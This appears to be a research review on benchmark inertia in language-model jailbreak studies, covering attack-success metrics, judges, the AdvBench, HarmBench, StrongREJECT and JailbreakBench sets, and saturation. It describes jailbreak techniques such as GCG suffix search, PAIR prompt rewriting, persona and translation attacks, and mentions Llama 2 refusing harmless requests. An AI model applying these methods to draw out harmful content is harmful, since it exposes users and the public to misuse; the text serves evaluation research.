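# Benchmark inertia in language model jailbreak research

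## What does a jailbreak paper measure, and with what?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce content its safety training or filters would normally block. Researchers have been publishing automated methods for finding such inputs since 2023, and *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, compares 34 attacks. The main result in a paper proposing a new attack is usually its attack success rate (ASR), the share of tested harmful requests for which a judge counts the attack as a success.

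To get that number, researchers need a model to attack, a list of harmful requests and a way to score the answers. Papers still often take all three from a small stock of material from 2023 and 2024, although the models people use have changed a great deal since. Benchmark inertia is the continued use of old test models, prompt sets and scoring rules after the systems they represented have changed. How much it matters depends on what an ASR measures.

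### From request to score

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) includes a sample record that shows the whole process for one test item. The harmful request is for a phishing email that tricks people into revealing their login details. The attack is PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request. The target, or model under attack, is Vicuna-13B, an open chat model from 2023. The record logs 30 queries to the target, with five needed to reach the jailbreak. It also stores the final prompt, Vicuna's response and a verdict of "true".

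The verdict comes from the judge, which can be a rule, a classifier, another language model or a person. Chao and colleagues write the attacker's task as a search for a prompt $P$ such that

$$\text{JUDGE}(\text{LLM}(P), G) = \text{True},$$

where $G$ is the original harmful goal. Note that the judge compares the response with $G$ and not with $P$. Xu and colleagues give the reason: an attack may change the wording so much that the rewritten prompt no longer shows what the attacker wanted.

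A judge also needs a definition of success, and the definitions differ. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) counts a clear attempt as success. If a model asked for a keylogger writes one that doesn't run, the attack has still succeeded, because the benchmark is meant to measure the model's safety separately from its skill. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) measures whether the response would be useful to the attacker. The broken keylogger could therefore pass the HarmBench test and score poorly on StrongREJECT without either judge having made a mistake.

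Researchers then repeat the process over the whole list. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the usual calculation as

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\exists\, t \le K_i : J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1\right].$$

Here $q_i$ is one of $n$ requests, $y_{it}$ is the target's response on attempt $t$, $J$ is the judge, and $K_i$ is the number of responses the attack draws for that request, up to a fixed limit (the response budget). A request counts as a success if any one of its responses does. An ASR of 80% therefore means that the attack succeeded at least once on 80% of the requests, though the model may have refused most of the attempts.

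Mazeika and colleagues instead define the ASR for a single request as the fraction of attack prompts that succeed. If an attack produces ten prompts for one request and one succeeds, the ASR for that request is 10% by their definition and 100% by the formula above.

### Access, and the difference between a model and a product

An attacker with white-box access can compute directly with the model's parameters, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, as a customer of a commercial service does. In practice, white-box research needs an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. Researchers can also develop an attack on an open-weight model and test whether it transfers, meaning that it also works on a closed model.

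The target can also be a model together with the protections around it. Mazeika and colleagues distinguish model-level defences, such as safety training and system prompts, from system-level defences, which leave the model itself unchanged. The main examples of system-level defences are filters that screen the user's input before it reaches the model, or the model's output before it reaches the user. In 2024 they described filtering as the most widely used defence in production, though their own experiments concentrated on model-level defences. A frontier system, meaning a leading developer's current model as deployed, comes with filters, monitoring and account rules.

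In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) noticed that Claude's chat interface seemed to filter text before it reached the model, while the API did not. The same attack on the same model could therefore have a different success rate through each interface. An ASR measured on a downloaded copy of Llama 2 describes only the model, without any surrounding filter.

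### The standard kit

Many of the tools used in jailbreak research come from the 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues. It introduced GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), an attack that uses a model's gradients to guide a search for a text suffix. The team built AdvBench to test it. Half of AdvBench consists of harmful strings for the model to reproduce exactly, and later papers mostly ignore this half. The other half is a list of harmful requests, which is what people usually mean by "AdvBench". The paper reports 500 requests, but the released list has 520.

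The team wrote 50 example requests by hand and had an "uncensored" variant of Vicuna generate more in the same style, five examples at a time. Their narrow aim was to collect requests that safety-trained models would refuse if asked directly, so that they could credit any compliance to the attack. They also expected that the benchmark might need adjusting as developers changed what their models prohibit.

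Their two main white-box targets also became standard. LMSYS's *Vicuna* announcement describes a version of Meta's LLaMA fine-tuned on around 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. *Llama 2* (2023) is Meta's paper on LLaMA's successor, which includes chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Meta fine-tuned these chat models for safety and red-teamed them (deliberately tried to provoke bad behaviour).

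Vicuna and Llama 2 are very different targets. When Chao and colleagues tested both in 2024, a popular hand-written jailbreak worked on 90% of requests against Vicuna and none against Llama 2. PAIR succeeded on 69% and 0%. Some of Llama 2's apparent strength is probably a general tendency to refuse, since it also refused more than 60% of the harmless requests in the same benchmark, while Vicuna refused 9%. Another attack in the comparison still succeeded on 90% of requests against Llama 2.

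Three further benchmarks followed in 2024, each a response to problems with the evaluations before it.

Mazeika and colleagues built **HarmBench** to make attack papers comparable. They found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier work, with little overlap in the methods compared. They also found that nobody had standardised the maximum length of the model's response, which could shift the ASR by up to 30% under the older phrase-matching judges. HarmBench fixes this length at 512 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and supplies a trained classifier as judge. It reserves 410 of its 510 requests, which it calls behaviours, for testing and forbids tuning attacks or defences on them. The first round covered 18 attack methods and 33 models.

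**StrongREJECT** addressed exaggerated success rates. Souly and colleagues re-ran a published attack that translates requests into Scots Gaelic. The original paper had claimed 43% success against GPT-4, but they got mostly vacuous or incoherent answers. They attributed the exaggeration to judges that give credit merely for not refusing, and to request lists with repetitive, vague or unanswerable items. Their own requests have checkable answers that a person with internet access could write up within an hour. They discarded any candidate request that at least one of nine well-known models answered without a jailbreak.

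**JailbreakBench** aimed mainly to make jailbreak research reproducible. Chao and colleagues complained that papers withheld their attack prompts, relied on closed code, or tested against commercial services that changed over time. They set up a public store of attack prompts and responses. They also paired each of 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic, to catch models and defences that refuse everything. The benchmark supports four targets: Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Its instructions suggest that every submission include Vicuna and Llama 2, for direct comparison with earlier attacks. Its default response length is 150 tokens, which differs from the length HarmBench had just tried to make standard.

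Results for GCG show most clearly how much the evaluation setup contributes to a reported success rate. Zou and colleagues reported that GCG had 56% success against Llama-2-7B when they searched for a separate suffix for each request. Chao and colleagues also searched for a separate suffix for each request, with the same number of search steps, but reported 3% for GCG against Llama-2-7B. They attribute the gap between their GCG results and earlier ones mainly to harder requests and a more conservative judge.

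### How the request sets are related

The newer sets did not start from nothing. Each of them owes something to AdvBench.

| Set | Harmful requests | Where the requests came from | Judge supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (2023) | 520 | Generated by an uncensored Vicuna variant from hand-written examples | List of refusal phrases |
| AdvBench-50 (2023) | 50 | A subset of AdvBench without the near-duplicates | None of its own |
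| HarmBench (2024) | 510, of which 400 are text-only | Written by hand; 200 "standard" ones modelled on existing sets, including AdvBench and TDC 2023 | Fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, plus a separate check for copyrighted text |
| StrongREJECT (2024) | 313 | 221 new, 25 from AdvBench, 67 from six other sources | Scoring rubric for a language model, or a fine-tuned Gemma 2B |
| JailbreakBench (2024) | 100 | 55 new, 18 from AdvBench, 27 from TDC/HarmBench | Llama 3 70B with a custom prompt |

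TDC 2023, the Trojan Detection Challenge, was a competition whose red-teaming requests HarmBench later incorporated. JailbreakBench took 45% of its requests from AdvBench and TDC/HarmBench, so an attack that does well on both AdvBench and JailbreakBench has, to a fair extent, passed a similar test twice.

Chao and colleagues break down their results by source, which gives some idea of the effect. PAIR against Vicuna succeeded on 83% of the requests taken from AdvBench, 81% of those from TDC/HarmBench and 58% of the new ones. In ten of the twelve pairings of attack and target in their table that had any success, the AdvBench requests were easier than the new ones. Chao and colleagues consider the rates relatively consistent and attribute the differences to the mix of topics. They may be right, and with only 18 requests from AdvBench, a single one moves the rate by more than five percentage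 points. But the results on the 55 new requests are a better guide than the overall score to whether an attack works beyond AdvBench.

The sets are related by more than copying, and the amount of copying varies a lot between them. StrongREJECT is the most independent of the three, with 8% of its requests taken directly from AdvBench. HarmBench draws more on AdvBench's themes than on its text. *Refusing Intent, Not Form* (2026) checks 250 AdvBench requests against HarmBench and finds related aims but no duplicate prompts, so it does not claim that the two sets are fully independent.

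Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, describe AdvBench and HarmBench as seed data for later safety datasets. They counted more than 5,700 papers citing these two and their main derivatives, so the similarity among these datasets affects a large literature. It can also affect the results within a single paper. The adversarial tests in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) include AdvBench, a rewritten 50-request subset of AdvBench, StrongREJECT, and attacks on the 100 JailbreakBench requests. Good scores on all four are useful, but because the tests are related, they amount to fewer than four independent confirmations.

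### Old targets, fixed requests, old judges

Benchmark inertia has three parts: old targets, fixed requests and old judges. A paper can have one without the others. Old targets are models such as Vicuna and Llama 2 that stand in for the systems people use now. Fixed requests are lists such as AdvBench that stay the same while developers train new models and build new filters. Old judges are scoring rules reused from earlier papers, whether or not they suit the responses that newer models and attacks produce.

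Updating the target models is the most visible fix, but it leaves the other two parts unchanged. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a defence on Qwen3 models, which were recent at the time, but used StrongREJECT with PAIR and GCG attack sets from JailbreakBench. Golchin and Wetter ran AdvBench and HarmBench requests against models including the newer Gemini 3 Pro, but they deliberately used old requests because they were testing the datasets themselves.

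Judges can be outdated too. One test in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (August 2026) counts a response as a jailbreak if it contains none of about 50 refusal phrases, a rule that goes back to 2023. Nguyen and colleagues (October 2026) used nearly all of the original setup: Llama 2, Vicuna, AdvBench-50 and a keyword judge. They included the keyword judge to compare it with other judges, and added Qwen3-8B as a newer target.

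Nguyen and colleagues also had a newer model, Qwen3-30B, apply the StrongREJECT scoring instructions from 2024, which updates only part of the judge. Souly and colleagues had used a different model when they checked their judge against human ratings, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that those checks do not establish the new judge's accuracy.

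## Why do current papers still use models and prompts from 2023?

### How common is the practice?

No one seems to have counted which targets, behaviour sets and judges are used in jailbreak papers from 2025 and 2026. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, with a survey of 37 papers from 2022 onwards that had many citations or had appeared at leading security and AI conferences. Most of these papers date from 2023 and 2024. At least 23 of the 37 used AdvBench or part of it, and at least 16 used keyword matching against a list of refusal phrases. The survey does not record which models the papers attacked.

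Huang and colleagues write that most work still uses AdvBench and keyword matching. Their table supports this for AdvBench, but fewer than half the papers used refusal keywords, and most of those also used a second judge. Keyword matching was already a minority choice in 2024. In *JailbreakEval*, Ran, Liu and colleagues (2024) reviewed nearly 90 papers from May 2023 to April 2024 and found that keyword matching made up 23.1% of usage, second to closed chat models such as GPT-4.

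More recent evidence is less direct. Golchin and Wetter's figure of 5,700 papers counts citations, and a paper can cite AdvBench without running it, or only to criticize it. The figure therefore shows how well known these sets are but doesn't measure how much they are used.

Xu and colleagues compared 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys in May 2026. By their count, 20 measured only an attack's success rate, not its stability between runs, its transfer to other models or its cost. This is inertia in what researchers measure, and it can persist even when all of a paper's target models are new. Only about half of the 28 covered different versions of a target model. Xu and colleagues warn that an attack may stop working on a newer version of the same model, so findings from a narrow set of targets can go out of date. Their own ten targets range from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral 7B, both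 from 2023, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-235B from 2025.

Seven recent papers give some idea of current habits, but they are not a random sample, so their proportions are not estimates for the field. Four propose attacks: *Advancing Jailbreak Strategies* (Ahmed, Kandula and colleagues, 2025), *Jailbreak Mimicry* (2025), *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) and *For Research Purpose Only* (He and Li, 2026). *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) tested combinations of defences. The other two, one by Golchin and Wetter and one by Nguyen and colleagues, critique how the field measures jailbreaks.

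| Paper | Date | Targets include | Source of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues | June 2025 | Vicuna and Llama models, including Llama 3 | SORRY-Bench |
| *Jailbreak Mimicry* | October 2025 | GPT-4, Llama 3, GPT-OSS, Gemini 2.5 Flash | AdvBench |
| Golchin and Wetter | February 2026 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4, Gemini 3 Pro | AdvBench, HarmBench, StrongREJECT |
| Luo and Han | September 2026 | Vicuna, Llama 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.4-mini | JailbreakBench |
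| Nguyen and colleagues | October 2026 | Llama 2, Vicuna, Qwen3-8B | AdvBench-50 |
| *Diagnose Before You Refine* | October 2026 | Baichuan2, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 5.5 | AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct |
| He and Li | November 2026 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AdvBench-50, HarmBench |

Six of the seven papers in this sample tested at least one model from 2025 or later, and He and Li built their main results on leading commercial models. But all seven papers drew their requests from sets released in 2023 or 2024. The judges often date from the same years. *Diagnose Before You Refine* used the ones that came with HarmBench and StrongREJECT, and He and Li used GPT-4, Llama Guard and the HarmBench classifier. An explanation of benchmark inertia therefore has to cover why papers use old requests on new models, as well as why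 they use old models.

### Gradients and computing time

As Ahmed and colleagues point out, gradient attacks such as GCG can only be run on open models, because they need the target's weights.

Only some attacks require an open model. Of the 34 attacks that Xu and colleagues compare, six need full access to the target's internals and three use an open model as a stand-in for a closed target. The other 25 only need to send prompts and read replies. The need for gradients also doesn't explain why researchers choose old open models, since newer ones such as Qwen3 and GPT-OSS have downloadable weights too.

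Researchers may stay with an old open model such as Llama 2 because their code already works on it and moving to another model takes work. Every chat model expects its input in a particular template, with exact markers and spacing. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, show that mishandling a single whitespace token can cut GCG's success rate against Llama 2 by 28%. The error is hard to spot because such spaces often disappear when the software converts the model's output back into text, so somebody has to check for it by hand on each new model. The standard target replies are also a problem, because nearly all of them begin with "Sure, here". A model that would naturally begin its answer some other way is harder to optimise against, so it looks safer than it is.

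Computing time is the other obvious constraint. Beyer and colleagues calculate that GCG with its default settings needs 256,000 forward passes for each harmful request, a forward pass being one run of the model over a piece of text. It also needs 500 backward passes, which supply the gradients. That works out at 512 candidate suffixes for each of 500 search steps. For a single target model, the total comes to

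$$50 \times 256{,}000 = 12.8 \text{ million}$$

forward passes on AdvBench-50, and about 133 million on the full list of 520 requests.

PAIR needs less compute, but still a lot. It may need up to 60 responses from the target and another 60 from the model that rewrites the request. At 500 tokens per response, Beyer and colleagues put this at 60,000 forward passes per request, not counting judging.

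These costs push researchers towards small models and short lists of requests. Nguyen and colleagues adapted their attacks to the models and computing resources they had, and ran GCG for 250 steps, half the default. Beyer and colleagues found papers that tested on only 40, 50 or 100 requests, often without explaining how they were chosen. Testing on a subset saves one team money, but the next team must rerun the baselines on the same subset for a fair comparison, so the field may spend more overall.

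Still, a small model doesn't have to be old. Running an attack on Qwen3-8B, from 2025, should take about as much compute as running it on Llama-2-7B. Using the older model saves work mainly because other people have already published results for it.

### Existing baselines

Huang and colleagues suggest that researchers have to use the same set-up as earlier papers because a new attack must be compared with something. They call this speculation, but several recent papers give similar reasons. *Jailbreak Mimicry* describes AdvBench as a de facto standard and cites its use in other recent studies as the reason for choosing it. Luo and Han chose their first six targets because earlier work often used them, and weighed "prior adoption" alongside quality and efficiency when picking their requests and judge. He and Li say they follow the literature in using AdvBench-50.

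Each of these choices makes sense on its own. If everyone else has reported results on AdvBench, readers of a paper that uses only a new list can't tell whether a result of 60% is high. Leading AI companies have the same problem. Beyer and colleagues note that even teams with large internal test sets keep public ones central to their papers so that readers can compare the results with academic work. However, Nguyen and colleagues give reasons to doubt that the results are comparable.

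The need for comparable baselines is probably the main reason papers reuse old requests, since it applies equally to a paper on Vicuna and to one on Gemini 3.1 Pro. It is also probably why adding a new target is easier than replacing a list of requests. A researcher can run the familiar requests on one more model and still have a full table of baselines, but with new requests they would have to rerun every baseline.

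Reviewers probably sometimes ask for familiar comparisons, which may add to the pressure, but nobody seems to have measured how often they do. Huang and colleagues do not say whether the pressure they suspect comes from reviewers or from authors trying to anticipate reviewers' requests.

Researchers also have a practical reason to keep using targets with a reputation for safety, because they can't show that a jailbreak works on a model that already answers harmful requests when asked directly. Huang and colleagues left out Mixtral-8x7B because it failed to refuse about 40% of AdvBench, and kept Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 among their targets because these were relatively safe. But a model can keep its reputation for safety after the models it was compared with are out of date. *SEMA* (February 2026), which studies attacks spread over several turns of conversation, describes Llama-3.1-8B as widely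 regarded as strongly safety-aligned, though the model was by then about a year and a half old.

### Code that already works

Existing software makes the old set-up even easier to use. *Paper2Skill* (2026), which is about turning published attacks into reusable test components, describes how shared frameworks save work. EasyJailbreak, for example, splits attacks into parts that researchers can recombine. Somebody still has to understand each new attack and translate it into the framework's format.

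The same applies to judges. Ran and colleagues attribute the popularity of keyword matching to its minimal cost and ease of setup. For comparison, they cite a team that paid human annotators $27.50 an hour. Papers also tend to introduce test data and judges together. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared judges on two existing datasets, each from a paper that had also introduced one of the judges under test. It acknowledges that a judge and its dataset may share assumptions about what counts as a jailbreak. A team that reuses both is likely to inherit those assumptions without noticing.

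However, Beyer and colleagues report that many researchers still build new attacks in separate repositories because they find the common toolkits inflexible, unreliable and too complicated. These researchers may also worry that nobody will maintain a toolkit in the long run, since academics get little career credit for maintenance.

The most systematic evidence comes from *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, by Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026). They looked for every benchmark paper from 30 November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to 1 November 2024 on three safety problems. They found 31, of which 12 were about jailbreaks, 13 about hallucination and 6 about prompt injection, in which an attacker plants malicious instructions in a model's input.

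Two doctoral researchers independently tried to run the code for each benchmark. They followed the authors' instructions, allowed up to four hours for set-up and debugging, and kept the better of the two results. Counting benchmarks with no public code as failures, only 39% of the 31 benchmarks had code that ran without modification, including four of the 12 jailbreak benchmarks (33%). With modifications allowed, 68% of the 31 had code that ran, but getting it to run took about two hours on average. The usual problems were mismatched software versions and file paths that did not exist on the tester's machine.

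Chu and colleagues then used citations per day since release, excluding self-citations, as a proxy for benchmark adoption. Benchmarks with runnable code had significantly more citations per day than those with no accessible code (p = 0.004), as did benchmarks whose code ran without changes (p = 0.005). Benchmarks whose code needed changes did not differ significantly from those with no accessible code.

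This fits the idea that researchers choose what they can run, but it is weaker evidence than it appears. The study did not find a significant difference between code that ran straight away and code that needed fixing, which is the comparison that would matter most to a researcher choosing between two published benchmarks. Citations are also an imperfect measure of use, as the 5,700 figure showed.

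Adoption also correlated strongly with author prominence. The rank correlation between a benchmark's citations per day and the highest h-index among its authors was 0.71. (The h-index measures how many well-cited papers a person has written.) Standard measures of code quality had no significant correlation with adoption.

Chu and colleagues stress that their findings are correlational. Famous authors may attract citations because of their names or because they write better benchmarks, and the study cannot separate the two. It also ends in November 2024, so it is better evidence of how some benchmarks first became popular than of why a team in late 2026 would keep using them.

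Benchmark code can also stop working when a library it depends on changes. Of the 27 benchmarks with public repositories, 21 used OpenAI's Python library, and version 1.0 of that library broke programs written for earlier versions. Six of the 21 had version problems or mixed old and new commands. The two testers both got these benchmarks running, but in different ways. One rewrote the commands, while the other added a compatibility layer or altered the library itself. A reader who saw only the benchmark's name in a paper would not know that the code differed.

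### Commercial models as targets

Testing a commercial model is more expensive and more complicated than testing a downloaded copy of Vicuna. Luo and Han allowed each attack between 5 and 80 queries per request, depending on the type of attack. With 19 attacks and 100 requests, this adds up to as many as 56,900 queries for each target, before any testing of defences. They tested defences against their chosen attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, partly to save money, and later checked the results on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Since GPT-3.5 is also a commercial model, researchers may choose old targets to save money even when they don't need open weights.

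Commercial models also change. Ahmed and colleagues say that changing safeguards on GPT and Claude have made earlier results increasingly hard to replicate, and that GPT now refuses most of the attacks they had seen reported. If a company updates a model without announcing it, a team that fails to replicate a result cannot tell whether it made a mistake or tested a different version of the model. Ran and colleagues raise the same concern about closed models used as judges, because an update could change the scores even if the attack and the target stayed the same.

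That is a good reason to want a frozen target for replication, but it is also a reason not to rely on one alone. If most published attacks no longer work on the current version of GPT, that is one of the most useful things a paper could report, and an experiment on Vicuna could not show it.

Terms of use may also deter researchers from testing commercial models. Harmful requests, as He and Li define them, violate the providers' service agreements, so anyone who tests them on a commercial system is sending requests the provider prohibits. Some researchers may worry about losing their accounts, but it is unknown how many avoid commercial models for this reason.

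Finally, researchers who find a weakness in a live system generally have to consider telling its developer. He and Li say they are coordinating with providers on countermeasures, and after disclosure they added a follow-up test of the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. This coordination takes time, and if the countermeasures worked, nobody could reproduce the original result on the live system. A 2023 research model requires much less coordination because nobody can patch its existing copies.

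None of these complications explains old request lists, though. He and Li accepted them all and still used AdvBench-50.

### Reuse elsewhere in machine learning

Machine learning researchers have always reused test sets, and it has not stopped progress. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge this when they present counterarguments to their own criticisms. They cite a 2024 study by Salaudeen and Hardt, who found that improvements in model architecture made on one dataset often held up when the data changed. They also mention that image generation advanced quickly while critics complained that its standard metrics were biased. And they cite work on MMLU, a general knowledge test with more than 15,000 questions, where 100 carefully chosen questions were enough to approximate a language model's full score.

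If jailbreak research worked the same way, an attack that did better on Vicuna and AdvBench would usually do better on other models and prompts, and the age of the test would matter little.

The closest precedent for jailbreak research is probably research on adversarial examples in computer vision, where tiny changes to an image make a classifier mislabel it. Beyer and colleagues describe that problem as largely unsolved after a decade of considerable work. They partly blame faulty evaluations that hid which methods worked.

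Security research also differs from ordinary benchmarking because developers can train the next model to refuse a published jailbreak, whereas a better image classifier does not make next year's photographs harder to classify. Luo and Han tested three attacks that tell the model to play a fixed persona. All three succeeded on at least 95% of requests against Vicuna. Against GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, none succeeded on more than 1%, which was worse than sending the harmful requests with no attack at all. Luo and Han think developers have probably trained their models against such personas since then.

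The results on architectures therefore lend some support to the idea that some findings still hold when the test changes, but they are weak evidence that an old ranking of attacks still holds.

### The case for old open models

One advantage of old targets is that their weights are fixed, so a copy of Llama 2 downloaded in 2026 can be identical to one from 2023. When two teams reported success rates of 56% and 3% for GCG on Llama-2-7B, they could rule out an unannounced update to the model, which they could not have done with certainty for a commercial system. They could then look for the cause in the requests, the judge and the settings.

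Fixed weights also make controlled experiments possible. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama-3.1-8B and measured how the attack success rate changed when they varied one detail at a time, such as the chat template or the model's numerical precision. Such work requires full control over the target model. Its main conclusion, that small details can change the success rate, would hold even if no one still used the model.

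The study of mechanisms benefits even more. Xu and colleagues propose a measure called depth of disruption, the distance between a model's average internal representations of successful and failed prompts. Other researchers alter a model's internal representations while it runs to see whether its refusals disappear. Neither is possible through a commercial API. Findings about Llama 2's internals are valid for that model and give researchers something definite to look for in newer ones.

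Cost is another reason. Beyer and colleagues argue that small, cheap tests let researchers with limited resources try out ideas quickly, and that 50 requests can be enough when the effect is large. If a paper claims only that a new type of attack can work at all, testing it on one cheap model may be enough.

An experiment on a downloaded model also cannot directly harm a live service or its users. But an attack developed on an open model may transfer to a live one, and published results can contain harmful material. Chu and colleagues found 1,803 stored responses in JailbreakBench's public archive, 940 of them marked as successful jailbreaks, with no usage warning in the repository. A downloaded model's weights stay fixed, but other parts of a project can still go out of date, and Chu and colleagues did not find that benchmarks using local models were systematically easier to run than those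 using commercial APIs.

Most of these arguments apply equally to newer open models such as Qwen3-8B, which has fixed weights, runs at a similar cost and allows the same access to its internals. The only advantage Llama 2 and Vicuna gain from their age is a large stock of earlier results, which matters a great deal to someone replicating a 2023 paper but much less to someone proposing a new attack in 2026.

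Luo and Han chose weak targets, Vicuna and GPT-3.5, for their defence tests because attacks succeed on them more often, which makes a defence's effect easier to see. This is reasonable for testing defences, since a defence can prevent little if an attack already fails 98% of the time.

The same weakness makes it hard to compare attacks on Vicuna. In Luo and Han's tests, 15 of the 19 attacks scored above 90% on it, and five scored 100%. Vicuna also answered 98 of the 100 harmful requests without any attack when they asked each one up to 80 times. A new attack that scores 95% on Vicuna might therefore be excellent or add almost nothing. On Claude Sonnet 4, by contrast, only one of the 19 attacks succeeded on more than half the requests.

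An old target model is still a sound choice for checking an earlier result, measuring how a judge or a setting affects scores, studying how refusal works inside a particular model, or showing that a new kind of attack is possible. To learn which attack is strongest now, or how easily people can misuse the systems they have access to in 2026, researchers need to test those systems.

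## Do the fixed prompt sets still tell models apart?

Old requests can still be useful on new models if scores differ between models or attacks. A test is saturated when its scores are so close to 0% or 100% that it no longer distinguishes the models or attacks being compared. The fixed request lists are now saturated at both ends. Current models refuse nearly all the requests when researchers ask directly, and the strongest attacks succeed on nearly all the requests against older models.

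### Scores near 0%

Golchin and Wetter removed close duplicates from AdvBench and put the remaining 207 requests to ten models without any attack. On average, the models gave a harmful answer 3.86% of the time. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave none, GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2 gave one each, GPT-4o mini gave two, Gemini 3 Pro gave four, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave five. A gap of five requests in 207 could be chance, so these results aren't enough to rank the seven models.

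AdvBench still picks out the weakest models. Llama 3.3 70B answered 21 of the requests, and a fast, non-reasoning version of Grok 4 answered 37. HarmBench results vary more widely, from 0.5% for GPT-4o to 36% for Grok 4 on its 200 standard requests. Zero is a good score, and a developer whose model gets it has good reason to keep running the test in case a later version does worse. But the test can't show which of two models is better if both score zero.

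Small errors also matter more when scores are low. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compares Llama 2 and Llama 3 under the GCG attack. Human labels put the attack's success rate at 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, which is not a significant difference. A few dozen misjudged responses were enough to change which model looked more vulnerable. The paper reports that the HarmBench classifier gave rates of 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, while OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% for Llama 2 and 7.7% for Llama 3.

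Some of the remaining "successes" may not be failures of safety training. Beyer and colleagues note that AdvBench includes questions about drugs that are illegal only in some countries, and that not every developer would want its model to refuse these questions. A score of 1% or 2% could partly reflect disagreement about what a model should refuse.

AI companies' private tests have saturated as well. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), its standard set of disallowed requests "no longer provides a useful signal of incremental changes". OpenAI replaced the set with harder conversations modelled on real use, which it was still using in the GPT-5.6 system card. The GPT-5 card also includes a test that adds known jailbreaks to harmful requests. On that test, the reasoning version of GPT-5 answered safely 99.5% to 99.9% of the time, depending on the category, and the older o3 did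 so 98.5% to 99.5% of the time. OpenAI described the two as generally on par.

A test on which models score near the maximum can still separate them if it is large and strictly graded. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports results on harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time (± 0.73 points) and Claude Opus 5 did so 96.34% of the time (± 0.16). Margins this narrow suggest that the test used thousands of responses. On a list of 50 requests, the same gap would be less than one request. Anthropic graded conservatively to see more kinds of failure, and traced most of the gap to requests about illegal substances.

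### Scores near 100%

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025) reported the best-known results at the other end in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, first released in 2024. They adapted their attack to each target, tested it on AdvBench-50, and counted a success only when GPT-4, acting as judge, gave the response 10 out of 10. They reached 100% on Vicuna-13B, all three sizes of Llama 2, Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, several Claude models, and R2D2, a model that the HarmBench team had trained specifically to resist GCG.

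The scores are slightly too high because the judge counted some failed attacks as successes. When Andriushchenko and colleagues read the responses themselves, they found that about 20% of the apparent successes on Claude 2.1 were false positives, compared with less than 5% on the other models. This hardly affects their main conclusion that none of these models could withstand an attacker who adapted to it.

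The simplest version of the attack scored 0% on Llama-2-7B, an intermediate version 50% and the full version 100%, so in 2024 the list could still show which version was better. A later attack on the same model and list can at best match the full version. Even if it were more efficient, the success rate alone wouldn't show that. For example, an earlier attack reached 92% on Llama-2-7B with ten restarts, but only 46% with one.

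Attack success rates on somewhat newer open models are approaching the same limit. *ECHO* (2026), which presents an optimisation-based attack, reports success at or near 100% on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in two HarmBench categories, cybercrime and chemical and biological harm. He and Li, however, found that four established attacks all scored 0% on AdvBench-50 against GPT-5.6 Sol. The same 50 requests can therefore fail to separate attacks because they are too easy on one model or too hard on another.

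### Why extreme scores say so little

Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, explain the problem with the Rasch model, which comes from educational testing. It gives each model $m$ an ability $\theta_m$ and each test item $x$ a difficulty $\beta_x$. The probability that the model passes, which here means responding safely, is

$$p = \sigma(\theta_m - \beta_x),$$

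where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

Under this statistical model, the information that one response provides about a language model's ability is $p(1-p)$. This is highest, at 0.25, when the language model passes half the time. When it passes 98% of the time, the information falls to about 0.02, so about 13 such items provide as much information as one that it passes half the time.

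Wang and colleagues tried to build a test that avoids saturation. They ran each item 40 times on nine reference models and kept those that at least one model passed between 20% and 80% of the time. This left 293 items for harmful requests. They then tried five models from other developers, and three refused more reliably than any reference model, so the team had to generate harder items for them. A list fixed in 2023 is probably a poor fit for newer models, since even a test designed in 2026 to have the right difficulty needed extending almost at once.

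One reasonable objection to concentrating on items that models pass half the time is that a company may care more about a rare, severe failure than about a model's average position on a scale. But finding rare failures requires a great many attempts at the most serious requests, and AdvBench-50 doesn't provide those either.

The small number of requests is a problem in itself. Beyer and colleagues recommend reporting a Clopper-Pearson interval, which gives the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with a result. For $s$ successes on $n$ requests, the 95% interval is

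$$B(0.025;\ s,\ n-s+1) < p < B(0.975;\ s+1,\ n-s),$$

where $p$ is now the attack's true success rate and $B$ gives the point below which that share of a beta distribution lies. In their example, 75 successes on 150 requests give an interval from 41.7% to 58.3%.

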